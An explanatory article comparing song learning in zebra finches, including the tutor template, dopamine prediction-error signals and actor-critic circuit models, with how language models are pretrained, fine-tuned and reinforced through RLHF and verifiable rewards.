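# Songbird learning and the role of imitation before reinforcement learning from human feedback

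## How do a zebra finch and a language model each learn?

The zebra finch (*Taeniopygia guttata*) is a small songbird in which only the males sing. Each male learns one song in his first three months by copying an adult, then repeats it with little change for the rest of his life. A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It also starts by copying. Its developers first train it to predict enormous quantities of existing text. They then adjust it by reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries things out and comes to repeat whatever scored well. When the scores derive from people's judgements about which answers are better, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

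Neuroscientists commonly describe the finch's practice as reinforcement learning too, so the two fields share a lot of vocabulary. But nobody has put a finch and a language model through the same test, so any comparison between them is an analogy. Findings about one can suggest what to look for in the other but cannot show how it behaves.

### Listening, babbling, practice

A young male zebra finch first listens to and memorises the song of an adult male, his tutor, who is usually his father. Gadagkar's *Dopamine for performance evaluation* puts this period at roughly 20 to 40 days after hatching. The stored memory is called his template, and he later judges his own singing against it. Most finches have a template by about day 35, a date that goes back to Bohner's *Early acquisition of song in the zebra finch, Taeniopygia guttata* (1990). In that study, males that stayed with their fathers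 only until day 35 went on to sing copies as complete as those of males that stayed until day 100.

The song a young male zebra finch has to copy is short. It has two to seven distinct sounds, called syllables, which the adult repeats in the same order. Each performance of the song is called a rendition.

His first attempts, called subsong or babbling, have no pattern. Leitão and Gahr (2024), in *Babbling opens the sensory phase for imitative vocal learning*, recorded untreated males all day and dated the first babbles to day 27, give or take three days. Earlier reports had ranged from day 25 to day 40, and they point out that the first babbles are rare and quiet enough for a human observer to miss. The usual account, in which the bird listens first and sings afterwards, is a simplification, because a finch that starts babbling at day 27 may still be memorising at day 35.

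Between day 45 and day 50, recognisable pieces of the tutor's song start to appear. In this stage, called plastic song, the bird has syllables, but their sound and order still vary from one rendition to the next. In *Neuronal Intrinsic Physiology Changes During Development of a Learned Behavior*, Ross, Flores and colleagues (2017) counted a bird as having reached plastic song once the acoustic variance of his syllables, a composite of pitch and how tonal or noisy the sound is, had risen more than 70 per cent above its level in subsong.

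*Statistical learning in songbirds* (Fehér, Ljubičić and colleagues, 2017) plots this change. Each dot is a syllable that a bird sang on a given day, placed by its duration and by how much its frequency changes. Early in development the dots form one diffuse cloud. At about day 50 clumps begin to appear, and these tighten until each holds a single type of syllable. A finch sings about a million syllables during this process, without coaching or food rewards. In Duke University School of Medicine's *How songbirds learn to sing, one brain connection at a time*, the neurobiologist Drew Schreiner describes birds that sing thousands of times a day for over a month and assess themselves against the song they remember.

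The song crystallizes, or becomes highly repeatable, at about 90 days. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, use that age and put the start of plastic song at day 40. Fehér and colleagues put crystallization nearer day 100, while *Variable and slow-paced neural dynamics in HVC underlie plastic song production* puts the end of subsong at about day 50 and the end of plastic song at about day 80. All the ages are approximate because the change is gradual and laboratories divide it into stages at different points.

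### The song circuit

Part of the zebra finch's brain is devoted almost entirely to song. It contains two pathways that both end at a region called RA (the robust nucleus of the arcopallium), which acts through the brainstem to control the muscles used for singing and breathing.

The direct motor pathway produces the song and runs from HVC (the letters are its full name) straight to RA. According to *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, HVC appears to supply precisely timed input, and RA neurons in an adult respond with nearly the same sequence of bursts each time he sings.

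The second route is a loop through the basal ganglia, a set of deep brain structures that birds share with mammals and that help both to learn movements by trial and error. It has three stations between HVC and RA:

- Area X, the part of the basal ganglia that serves song, receives dopamine, a chemical signal that carries information about how well a rendition went.
- A small region of the thalamus (DLM) passes Area X's output on to the forebrain.
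- LMAN, a forebrain nucleus, adds variation to the song and biases it towards versions that turned out better.

Schreiner, Brudner and colleagues (2026), in *A synaptic locus of song learning*, located where in this loop a young bird's learning first appears. They manipulated particular connections in juvenile zebra finches and traced rapid changes in song to the synapses through which cortex-like regions feed the basal ganglia. When they switched off activity at those synapses, the song became less mature. Changes took hours to consolidate. So while a finch is still practising, some of his newest learning is in the loop and, on the standard hypothesis, his older learning is further downstream.

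Many experiments on adult song used a different bird, the Bengalese finch. In *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds*, for example, Saravanan, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019) studied how male Bengalese finches correct pitch errors that they hear through headphones. The two species are related, but a Bengalese finch varies the order of its syllables more than a zebra finch does. An adult whose song varies more may well respond differently to reward, so every result should be reported with the species it came from.

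### Copying text

A language model begins with a long stage called pretraining. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this for trillions of tokens.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes training some of them on about 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. The developers then trained them on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, using the same objective, while increasing the length of text that a model can take in at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. Machines generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining text. It is still fair to say that such a model begins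 by copying people, but it does so partly indirectly, through this machine-generated text.

A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions of the same kind, since both occur in its training data. Supervised fine-tuning narrows this range by training the model, with the same method as before, to predict demonstrations of the behaviour developers want. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for this and later stages, uses 9 million samples totalling 44.5 billion tokens. The model is trained to predict only 27 billion of these tokens, because the developers mask out the user's words, the standing instructions and the output of tools, leaving only the assistant's part. Mathematics and long coding sessions make up under a fifth of the samples but nearly half of the tokens the model is trained to predict, so much of what it learns to copy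 is extended problem-solving.

In both stages, the training text supplies the right continuation at every step, and nobody scores the model's own answers. The model ends up with an imitation prior, which is the spread of behaviour a learner has acquired by copying before a given stage of reinforcement begins.

### Adding a reward

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action. A language model's action is the next token, given the text so far. The whole answer can also be treated as a single action, and Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the two views are equivalent in the usual setting. A finch's policy is whatever makes him more likely to sing one version of a syllable than another at a given point in the song.

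*Reward* is a number that measures how good the outcome was. No one gives a practising finch this number, so *Correctness is its own reward* concludes that such a learner must construct a reward internally, presumably by comparing what it hears with what it was aiming at.

Developers of language models construct the reward too, but outside the learner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lays out the standard procedure. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank or compare them. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. The usual fit is a Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

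$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. If they are equal, the formula predicts an even split among the people judging. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that 73 per cent will choose A, and if A scores two points higher, 88 per cent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

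Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) established this method. On instruction-following tasks, people preferred its answers to those of much larger models that had only been pretrained and given a well-chosen prompt.

Training of this kind can strengthen only what the learner tries. *Exploration* means trying actions other than the one most likely under the current policy. A young finch explores by varying his song each time he sings it. A language model explores because it draws each token at random from its own probabilities, so ten answers to one prompt will usually differ. If an excellent answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled, a few thousand samples will almost certainly miss it, and the model will get no reward for it.

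Developers usually also charge the model for moving away from where it started. They keep a frozen copy, the reference model, typically the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning, and subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the *KL divergence* (Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the current policy and that copy. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with the sum running over all possible actions $a$,

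$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

Take a prompt with only two possible answers, a plain one and a joke. The reference model gives the plain answer 90 per cent of the time and the joke 10 per cent. After some reinforcement the policy gives each half the time. The divergence is

$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$$

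An unchanged policy would have a divergence of zero. If the reference model had told the joke only 1 per cent of the time, the divergence for reaching the same even split would have been 1.61, about three times as large. If it had never told the joke, the divergence would have been infinite, and no finite reward could have offset the penalty. The penalty is the divergence multiplied by a weight called beta. At a beta of 0.1, the first shift reduces the reward by about 0.05 and the second by about 0.16.

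Brown and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps answers plausible by the standards of the fine-tuned model. It also guards against the policy collapsing onto a few outputs or drifting into degenerate text that the reward model happens to score highly.

### A program as the judge

Since about 2024 a second kind of reward has become at least as important. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, such as whether a final number is correct or whether code passes its tests. In the version *DéjàQ* (2026) describes, the reward is 1 or 0 and the KL penalty stays. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), developers made the change because a policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, and because reward models had done little for hard reasoning problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant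 approach for building reasoning models and agents. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) expected that RLHF would be seen in retrospect as the step that led developers to RLVR.

Verma (2026), a practitioner, writes in *What Broke & Why* that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste using a learned judge, and RLVR teaches judgment using a program. Real pipelines combine these methods. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* has eight stages, and *K2-Horizon* describes a final round of supervised fine-tuning that repairs gaps found in testing. Because copying can return late in training, an imitation prior must be defined for a particular stage of reinforcement and can include more than what the model learned in pretraining.

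### What copying first might do

Reinforcement learning on language could hardly start from nothing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of twenty tokens, and a program that picked among them uniformly at random would almost never produce a sentence, let alone a good answer. Brown and colleagues call reinforcement learning on natural-language tasks completely infeasible without a policy from an earlier stage of training.

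Copying makes the later search possible and also sets its starting point. A model rarely samples behaviour that was rare in its training text, and the KL penalty discourages it from adopting such behaviour. A zebra finch past day 90 sings nearly the same song every time, so an outside reward has few variants to reinforce. Reinforcement can also weaken good parts of the copied behaviour that the reward fails to capture.

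## How does a young finch acquire its template, and what does that fix in advance?

Biologists inferred that the template exists by studying birds that could not hear themselves practise and birds that had no adult to copy. Nobody has located the whole template in a finch's brain.

### Deaf birds and isolated birds

The classic experiment used the white-crowned sparrow, which memorises songs months before it starts to practise them. Konishi (1965), in *The role of auditory feedback in the control of vocalization in the white-crowned sparrow*, deafened young birds before they began to practise. Some had already heard adult song, which they would have copied if they could still hear, but they developed highly abnormal songs with no trace of it. Sparrows deafened after their songs had crystallized kept them more or less intact.

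A young sparrow remembers something from his weeks of listening, but he has to hear himself sing to use it. If he had stored instructions for his muscles, he could have followed them even after going deaf.

Young zebra finches also develop abnormal song if they lose their hearing early, as Price found in *Developmental determinants of structure in zebra finch song* (1979). Unlike the sparrows' song, an adult zebra finch's song deteriorates over the weeks after deafening, as Nordeen and Nordeen found in *Auditory feedback is necessary for the maintenance of stereotyped song in adult zebra finches* (1992). This suggests that an adult finch still checks what he sings.

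Deafening is a blunt method because it removes every sound, not only the bird's own song. Rearing a bird without a tutor leaves his hearing intact. In *A mesocortical dopamine circuit enables the cultural transmission of vocal behaviour*, Tanaka, Sun and colleagues (2018) kept young males away from adult males until day 90, and these birds sang abnormally long and acoustically simple syllables. Seven control males in the same study, isolated from about day 45, copied their tutors normally, as Bohner's birds had. The control males had nobody to listen to during most of their practice, so they must have been working from memory.

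### Why a live tutor works better than a loudspeaker

Young zebra finches readily copy the song of an adult they interact with, but not a song they only hear from a loudspeaker. Tanaka and colleagues traced part of this difference to the periaqueductal gray (PAG), a midbrain region whose dopamine neurons reach HVC, the brain region where the song motor pathway begins.

Of 22 PAG neurons recorded in four juveniles raised without a tutor, 18 fired more while an adult male sang nearby. Silent males, females and recordings, even those of the bird's recent tutor, had no such effect. The firing did not keep time with the tutor's syllables and could outlast his song by hundreds of milliseconds. It seems to signal that a tutor is singing but to carry little information about what he sings. A fluorescent sensor showed dopamine rising in the juveniles' HVC in the same circumstances.

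To test whether dopamine mattered, researchers used a toxin to destroy the dopamine fibres in HVC. Seven birds treated at about day 30 failed to copy the tutor they were living with, and they sang like isolates as adults. Six birds treated at about day 45, after they had heard enough of the tutor's song, copied it normally. The damage was permanent in both groups, so the later group's success makes it unlikely that the earlier group failed only because the toxin disrupted their practice.

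A reversible version of the experiment narrowed the timing further. Juveniles with no previous tutor spent 90 minutes a day with one for five days. Drugs that blocked dopamine in HVC during those sessions prevented copying, while the same drugs given just after each session did not (five birds per group). The birds given the drugs during tutoring paid as much attention to the tutor as the others. Blocking dopamine in Area X during tutoring did not prevent copying, although dopamine there matters later, when the bird practises.

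Tanaka and colleagues then supplied the missing signal artificially. They made the PAG's fibres in HVC sensitive to light and stimulated them while a loudspeaker played an adult's song, ten times in half an hour on five consecutive days. The six treated birds copied the recording better than six controls did. The difference was statistically significant but not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.023), and the sample was small. The birds were more than 60 days old, well past the usual age for memorising a song, so a finch that has not met a tutor may stay ready to learn from one for longer.

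The memory can form quickly. In four juveniles, an average of 35 minutes with a singing tutor was enough for HVC neurons to start responding to his song with precise timing about an hour later. None had sung in the meantime, so hearing their own practice could not have caused the change.

### Writing a memory with light

Zhao, García-Oscos and colleagues (2019), in *Inception of memories that guide vocal learning in the songbird*, went further and created part of a template without any song. They worked on the connection into HVC from NIf, a region between the auditory and motor systems. According to Optics and Photonics News' *Teaching Birds a Song—with Light*, they gave NIf neurons a light-sensitive protein in young finches that had heard no adult song, then delivered pulses of blue light through an optical fibre. Some birds received short pulses and others long ones; *Scientists Create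 Memory of Courtship Song in Zebra Finches* (Mikyska, 2019) gives the range as 50 to 300 milliseconds.

After the birds had grown up and practised, those that had received short pulses sang noticeably shorter syllables than those that had received long ones. In TheScienceBreaker's *How Does Memory Guide Learning?*, Zhao and Todd Roberts, who led the work, write the two kinds of song as "d-d-d-d" and "daaaaaaaa".

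The birds learned only timing from the light. According to Mikyska, their pitch, harmony and amount of practice did not change. Headlines about implanted songs were therefore exaggerated, and Roberts said in Live Science's *Scientists Implant False Memories into Bird Brains* that teaching a finch a full melody without a tutor was still a long way off.

Even so, the implanted timing could displace a real tutor's. *Finding the Engram*, a dissertation on what appear to be the same experiments, reports that birds given light pulses while a live adult tutored them learned only from the pulses. In Mikyska's account, however, light blocked learning only if it came before the tutor did. The dissertation is closer to the experiments, and it leaves two explanations open. The pulses may have overridden other routes into memory, or a finch may have no other route for the timing of song.

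Birds whose pathway was destroyed before they met a tutor could not learn from him, but birds that lost it after tutoring copied him as usual. The pathway therefore helps form the memory but does not store it. The memory must be stored further downstream, in HVC or beyond, though Optics and Photonics News notes that the researchers could not say exactly where.

### What the bird brings with him

Even without a tutor, a finch develops a song with some structure. Untutored sparrows that can hear develop more normal songs than deaf sparrows do, so untutored birds must also be comparing their singing with something. The usual explanation is that a songbird inherits a rough version of its species' song and learns the detail from a tutor.

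Fehér, Wang and colleagues (2009) tested this in *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch* by using isolates, males that had grown up without a tutor, as the first tutors. Juveniles learned from them and then tutored the next generation, and so on. Some lineages lived as tutor-pupil pairs in soundproof chambers and others in a colony. In both settings the pupils copied the isolates' songs but changed certain features. The changes accumulated, and after three or four generations the songs had become similar to those of ordinary zebra finches.

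A bias too weak to restore normal song in one generation can nearly do so over several. If, for illustration, each pupil closes half the gap between his tutor's song and normal song, one-eighth of the gap remains after three generations and one-sixteenth after four. The same bias would be hard to see in an ordinary family, because the tutor's song is already normal and there is no gap to close.

The experiment could not show where the bias comes from. A pupil might remember a distorted version of an odd song, or remember it accurately but also judge his own singing by something else. Either would make the bias part of the template. The bias could also come from outside the template, if his breathing and vocal muscles make some sounds easier to produce than others.

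In *Genetic variation interacts with experience to determine interindividual differences in learned song*, Mets and Brainard (2018) measured an inherited bias in the song tempo of Bengalese finches. A computer tutored young birds from different families with synthetic songs at various speeds. A bird's family strongly influenced his adult tempo, while the speed he had heard had comparatively little effect. In a second group, which learned from live adults, experience mattered considerably more and inheritance much less.

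So how much a bird's genes determine his song depends on how well he is taught. The dopamine signal that a live tutor triggers in a zebra finch may explain the difference, since a computer presumably would not trigger it. But this is a guess, because it combines findings from two species.

### A circuit that cancels the tutor's song

These experiments show when the memory forms and part of the route it takes, but they don't explain how a finch compares his own song with it. In *Correctness is its own reward*, Gong and colleagues propose that a single circuit both stores the memory and compares it with incoming sound. They posted their model as a preprint in 2025, and the journal *eLife* published a version with reviews in September 2026.

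Auditory neurons in the model receive sound, along with timing signals from HVC, where different neurons burst at different moments of the song. While the tutor sings, each timing signal coincides with a particular sound. The circuit's connections gradually change until each timing signal triggers an opposite pattern of activity, which cancels the neurons' response to the sound that usually comes at that moment.

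In a simplified example with made-up numbers, the tutor's syllable pushes neuron A up by 4 units and neuron B down by 4 at one moment in the song. After learning, the circuit pushes A down by 4 and B up by 4 at that moment, so both stay quiet. Later, at the same point in his own song, the young bird sings a weak copy that pushes A up by only 1 and B down by only 1. A ends at −3 and B at +3, so B fires. If he sang the syllable perfectly, neither would fire. If he were deaf, no sound would offset the learned pattern, and B would reach +4. The remaining activity measures his error, and no part of the circuit has to store a recording that he could play back.

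Gong and colleagues built four versions, which differ in which connections can change:

| Neurons in the circuit | Connections that change | Cancellation when HVC's connections are sparse | Does overall activity rise when the song is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitatory only | HVC to excitatory | Worse | Yes |
| Excitatory and inhibitory | HVC to excitatory | Worse | Yes |
| Excitatory and inhibitory | Excitatory to excitatory | Better | No |
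| Excitatory and inhibitory | Excitatory to inhibitory, and back | Better | Yes |

In real finches, HVC sends few fibres to these auditory areas, so sparse connections are the realistic case. Those fibres are too few to store the whole opposite pattern.

The first three versions use an anti-Hebbian rule, which weakens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. The last uses the ordinary Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection instead. This still produces cancellation because the connection is inhibitory, so strengthening it suppresses the target neuron more.

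To choose between the versions, the researchers used recordings from the caudal mesopallium, an auditory region, in adult male zebra finches. The recordings covered 397 neurons in eight birds while a computer played 50-millisecond bursts of noise over a random half of song renditions, and 161 neurons in six birds before and after deafening. A small set of neurons became more active when noise spoiled the song, and a larger set did so after deafening. The last circuit in the table matched these recordings best.

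That result is weaker than it may sound, because all four versions produced some neurons that responded to errors. The choice between them therefore depends on how closely each one reproduced the spread of responses. The recordings also came from adults that had long since finished learning, so they cannot show a juvenile's circuit storing a song.

Training made the winning circuit more sensitive, so that a given departure from the tutor's song produced a larger response. It also shifted the input that produced the smallest response, from little or no sound early in training towards the tutor's song. The preprint of *Correctness is its own reward* presented these changes as successive phases. The *eLife* version puts less emphasis on their order but still finds that sensitivity develops faster.

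When the researchers scrambled the connection patterns that had changed fastest, the circuit became less sensitive to errors. They also removed the match between other patterns and the tutor's song, and the input that produced the least activity in the circuit shifted back towards silence. A bird with only the first half of this learning would be sensitive to errors but would measure them against the wrong target.

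They then checked whether the leftover activity was good enough to learn from. A simple reinforcement learner produced each syllable by mixing a set of ready-made sound patterns, and received as its reward

$$\text{reward} = -10 \times \text{average firing rate of the excitatory neurons}$$

A second component predicted the reward, and the learner adjusted its mixtures according to how far the actual reward differed from that prediction. It settled within 2,500 trials. It came to match every syllable of the target song with three of the circuits, but only some syllables with the third circuit in the table, whose overall activity hardly changed when the song was wrong. A real finch needs far more attempts, but he has to control muscles and breath, while the simulated learner only had to choose proportions.

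The *eLife* editors judged the study important and its approach solid, but had reservations about how well it justified its learning rules, circuit design and assumptions about sparse activity. One reviewer said that a good fit does not explain why the connections to and from inhibitory neurons matter, and suggested testing circuits in which only one of the two directions can change. The same reviewer questioned the emphasis on a rich pattern of errors across many neurons, since the simulated learner used only their average. In this reviewer's view, the learning test shows that the signal is sufficient but should not be treated as a model of how a finch's song circuit works. The other reviewer found the emphasis on anti-Hebbian learning confusing because the paper's best circuit uses the Hebbian rule, and noted that earlier work had already described self-guided reinforcement learning in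 songbirds.

The model also doesn't explain why finches learn so poorly from loudspeakers, since its learning rules don't depend on a live tutor or on dopamine. But it does require HVC to respond to the tutor's song at consistent moments. Tanaka and colleagues saw precisely timed responses in HVC only after a live tutor had sung, and the responses didn't appear in birds after they destroyed the dopamine fibres there. Dopamine might therefore give the circuit the timing it needs to begin the cancellation. This would connect the two findings, but it is still a conjecture.

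### A target before a skill

A finch that has just memorised his tutor's song cannot sing it yet. He has only a standard for judging his own sounds. In UT Southwestern's announcement of the light experiments, Roberts called what his team had implanted "behavioral-goal memories", which fits this distinction.

A language model can already produce text like its examples when pretraining ends, but a finch has hardly any such imitation prior when he finishes listening. His template is more like a reward model.

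The distinction is not entirely clear, because much of the evidence about the memory points to HVC, which controls singing. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong*, a review, describes sequences of activity in HVC that exist before a bird hears any tutor and later become tightly linked to its new song. In six of Tanaka and colleagues' juveniles, singing became more complex soon after a single tutoring session. Listening may well prepare the motor system as well as set a target, but any such preparation did not enable Konishi's deaf sparrows to sing what they had heard.

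Practice also does little to correct a bad target. Zhao and colleagues' long-pulse birds could hear themselves and had weeks to improve, but they ended up with abnormally long syllables because they had stored them that way. The pupils of Fehér's isolates drifted towards normal song, but each still copied most of the flaws in his teacher's song.

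## What does dopamine tell a bird that is practising?

A finch that has memorised a tutor's song still has to learn from each attempt to sing it. The leading explanation is that it does so using dopamine that reaches Area X from the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a region of the midbrain. In mammals, dopamine neurons in the VTA fire in a burst when a thirsty animal gets unexpected juice, and pause when expected juice does not arrive. A practising finch gets no such reward, so researchers first had to find out whether the same kind of neuron responds to how well the bird sings.

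### Spoiling a syllable at random

Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, made adult zebra finches hear mistakes that they had not made. A computer played a 50-millisecond sound over one chosen syllable of each bird's song, on a random 44 per cent of renditions on average. The sound was as loud as normal song and covered similar frequencies. For 10 birds it was a piece of their own song in the wrong place, and for the other 16 it was a synthetic, noisier sound. The distortions started days before the recordings, so the birds had time to get used to them.

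Of the 125 VTA neurons recorded in these 26 birds, 17 responded to the distortion, all in the same way. About 58 milliseconds after a distortion began, their firing fell by an average of 75 per cent for just under a tenth of a second. When the computer did not distort the syllable, their firing rose by an average of 77 per cent just after the distortion would have come. The researchers confirmed that 14 of the 125 neurons sent fibres to Area X, and 13 of those 14 were among the 17 that responded. Nearly all VTA neurons that project to Area X release dopamine.

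The rise is harder to explain than the fall. An undistorted syllable was just the bird's normal song, so neurons that only detected mistakes would not have responded to it. The rise makes sense if the bird had come to expect the syllable to sound bad about half the time.

Gadagkar and colleagues checked this in 10 birds by distorting two syllables of the same song, one in 49 per cent of renditions and the other in 20 per cent. Firing rose by 67 per cent when the first syllable was left undistorted, which was the bigger surprise, and by only 22 per cent when the second was.

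A simple dislike of the noise does not seem to explain the result. When the researchers played distorted and undistorted recordings of a bird's own song to him while he was silent, the same neurons responded alike to both. The birds were not flinching either, since small motion sensors showed that the distortions did not change how they moved while singing.

### Writing out the prediction error

These results fit a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. Let $R_t$ be how good rendition $t$ sounded to the bird and $V_t$ how good he expected it to sound. The *performance prediction error* is the difference between them, and the bird then uses it to update his expectation:

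$$\delta_t = R_t - V_t \qquad\qquad V_{t+1} = V_t + \eta\,\delta_t$$

The learning rate $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the expectation changes. If the bird keeps singing at the same standard, the expectation approaches that standard and the error shrinks to zero.

As a rough check, we can score an undistorted syllable 1 and a distorted one 0. For the syllable that the computer distorted 49 per cent of the time, the expectation settles near 0.51, so an undistorted rendition produces an error of +0.49. For the syllable distorted 20 per cent of the time, the expectation is 0.80 and the error is +0.20. Firing should therefore rise about two and a half times as much for the first syllable as for the second, and the measured ratio was about three.

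The formula is less accurate for bad surprises. It predicts errors of −0.51 and −0.80 for the two distorted syllables, so the rarer distortion should have caused the deeper pause. Firing actually fell by 59 and 63 per cent, which are not statistically distinguishable. The signal therefore seems to reflect the size of good surprises more precisely than the size of bad ones. Dopamine neurons in mammals also distinguish only weakly between bad surprises of different sizes.

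### An actor and a critic

A prediction error can change a song only if something supplies the expectation and something uses the error to alter the next attempt. In an *actor-critic* model, the critic predicts how well things will go, the actor chooses what to do, and the same prediction error trains both.

Chen and Goldberg (2020), in *Actor-critic reinforcement learning in the songbird*, propose where each part might be in the finch's brain. Their critic is the ventral pallidum, which sends fibres to the VTA. Most of the neurons recorded on that route paused just before the point in the song where distortions usually came, and this pause might represent a prediction of poor quality. Auditory areas supply information about how the syllable actually sounded, for comparison with that prediction.

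Area X is part of the actor, and three signals meet there. HVC supplies the current position in the song, LMAN supplies a copy of the variation it has just added, and the VTA supplies dopamine. Chen and Goldberg suggest that learning then goes as follows:

1. Signals from HVC and LMAN reach a neuron in Area X together, and this briefly tags the connection from HVC.
2. If the variation turns out better than expected, dopamine rises while the tag is still there and strengthens the connection.
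3. The next time the song reaches that point, Area X biases LMAN towards the same variation.

The tag is needed because dopamine is slow. A finch can control his sound to within 5 to 10 milliseconds, but the dopamine signal arrives about 50 milliseconds after an error and lasts about 100. Behavioural experiments suggest that the tag lasts about 100 milliseconds, since birds did not learn from noise that came later than that. So a burst of dopamine probably reinforces a 100-millisecond stretch of song, including any parts that were no better than usual.

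Parts of this hypothesis remain untested. Chen and Goldberg point out, for example, that nobody knows whether the bird's expectation depends only on the moment in the song or also on the particular variant the bird has chosen. They suggest a test in which a computer distorts only the low-pitched versions of a syllable but occasionally leaves one undistorted. If the bird expects low versions in particular to go badly, the rare undistorted ones should produce the largest dopamine bursts.

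Their account also begins with an adult bird whose HVC already has precise timing, and it does not explain how a young bird develops that timing. Distortion experiments in adults do not show that dopamine guides ordinary practice, when nobody is distorting the sound.

### Recording dopamine during practice

Kasdin and colleagues followed six juvenile male zebra finches from day 61 to day 100 of life, which covers much of plastic song and the first days of adult song. They tracked 25 syllables and compared the dopamine signal with the quality of each rendition, without distorting what the birds heard. Dopamine rose after relatively good renditions of 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after relatively poor renditions of all 25.

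The signal depended on how a rendition compared with about the last 11. The update rule above produces this kind of short memory. With a learning rate of one quarter, chosen only for illustration, the last 11 renditions would make up about 96 per cent of the bird's expectation. As he got better, a rendition that beat his expectation on day 61 could fall short of it on day 80, so the signal would keep favouring improvement.

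The dopamine signal also predicted how the song would later change. For example, if slightly higher-pitched versions of a syllable came with more dopamine, later renditions tended to be higher-pitched.

The researchers could not read a bird's template, so they measured the quality of each rendition by its closeness to the song that the same bird sang as an adult. That is a sensible substitute if his adult song matched his template. But if dopamine had pushed his song towards some arbitrary sound, his adult song would be close to that sound, and the renditions that had drawn the most dopamine would still look like the best ones. The measure therefore cannot fully separate a signal that tracks the template from one that only determines which song the bird ends up singing.

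The evidence is also correlational. In the Simons Foundation's *Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning* (2025), Gadagkar, who led the work, calls it the first demonstration that dopamine mediates the learning of a natural behaviour during development. That is a strong claim to make from recordings alone, because some other change in the brain could both raise dopamine and change the song.

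The journal later published a correction, *Author correction natural behaviour is learned through dopamine mediated reinforcement*, because a file conversion had cut off the peaks of the sound wave in 15.9 per cent of the audio data. The researchers repeated every analysis with the original audio and reported that their conclusions still held. They amended some of the results text, so exact counts may differ slightly between the two versions.

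### A second chemical in the same place

In the same issue of *Nature*, a separate group also found that dopamine in the song basal ganglia of juvenile zebra finches followed the quality of each rendition (Qi, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025, *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*), but they measured quality differently. *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning* (Qi, 2024), the dissertation behind the work, describes a neural network that estimated a syllable's age from its sound. Renditions that sounded older counted as more mature. This is still a measure of where the song was heading rather than of the template, so it shares some of the weakness of the adult-song measure. But the agreement between two laboratories makes it less likely that the result depends on one way of analysing sound.

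Qi and colleagues also found that, besides the VTA neurons, the motor side of the song system can raise dopamine locally in this region, through another chemical, acetylcholine. Electrical stimulation of HVC released dopamine in the song basal ganglia. Drugs that blocked one type of acetylcholine receptor reduced that release, but not the release caused by stimulating the VTA. The same drugs also reduced the rise in dopamine that accompanies singing.

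Blocking either the acetylcholine receptors or one class of dopamine receptor slowed young birds' learning without reducing how much they sang. But only dopamine consistently tracked the quality of the song. On one of the dissertation's three measures, acetylcholine was higher during the most mature renditions, but it did not track changes from one rendition to the next or how mature a rendition was relative to others in that session.

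The level of dopamine therefore does not reflect song quality alone. Some dopamine accompanies the act of singing, and in Qi's recordings the level also rose with the length and loudness of a syllable. *Author Correction* is a notice about errors in the length and loudness data. Some of those values had been matched with the wrong dopamine recordings, and the journal replaced the affected plots. The notice does not mention the relationship between dopamine and song quality.

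### Changing dopamine and watching the song

To show that dopamine causes learning, researchers have to change the dopamine and keep everything else the same. They have done this most precisely in adult zebra finches, by controlling neurons with light.

Chen and Goldberg summarise two studies from 2018, *A common neural circuit mechanism...*, by Hisey, Kearney and Mooney, and *A basal ganglia circuit sufficient to guide birdsong learning*, by Xiao and colleagues. In their summary, a brief burst of dopamine in Area X made birds sing the variation they had just produced more often afterwards, and a brief suppression made them sing it less often. The birds heard nothing unusual, so dopamine was enough to direct the change without any audible error.

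*Discrete evaluative and premotor circuits enable vocal learning in songbirds*, by Kearney and colleagues (2019), examined two inputs to the VTA. Activating the input from auditory cortex discouraged the song variations that came just before it, while activating the input from the ventral pallidum encouraged them. In the actor-critic account, the error is calculated from these two inputs.

*Expression of FoxP2 in the basal ganglia regulates vocal motor sequences* (2021) repeated the experiment over 3 to 12 consecutive days. A computer measured the pitch of one syllable and triggered the light on some versions but not others. The birds' pitch shifted whether the light excited the dopamine fibres or inhibited them. But by the third day, all the birds that received excitation had also begun to repeat syllables more at the beginning or end of the song. The researchers had tied the light only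 to pitch, so an artificial burst of dopamine can affect more of the song than the feature it is meant to reward.

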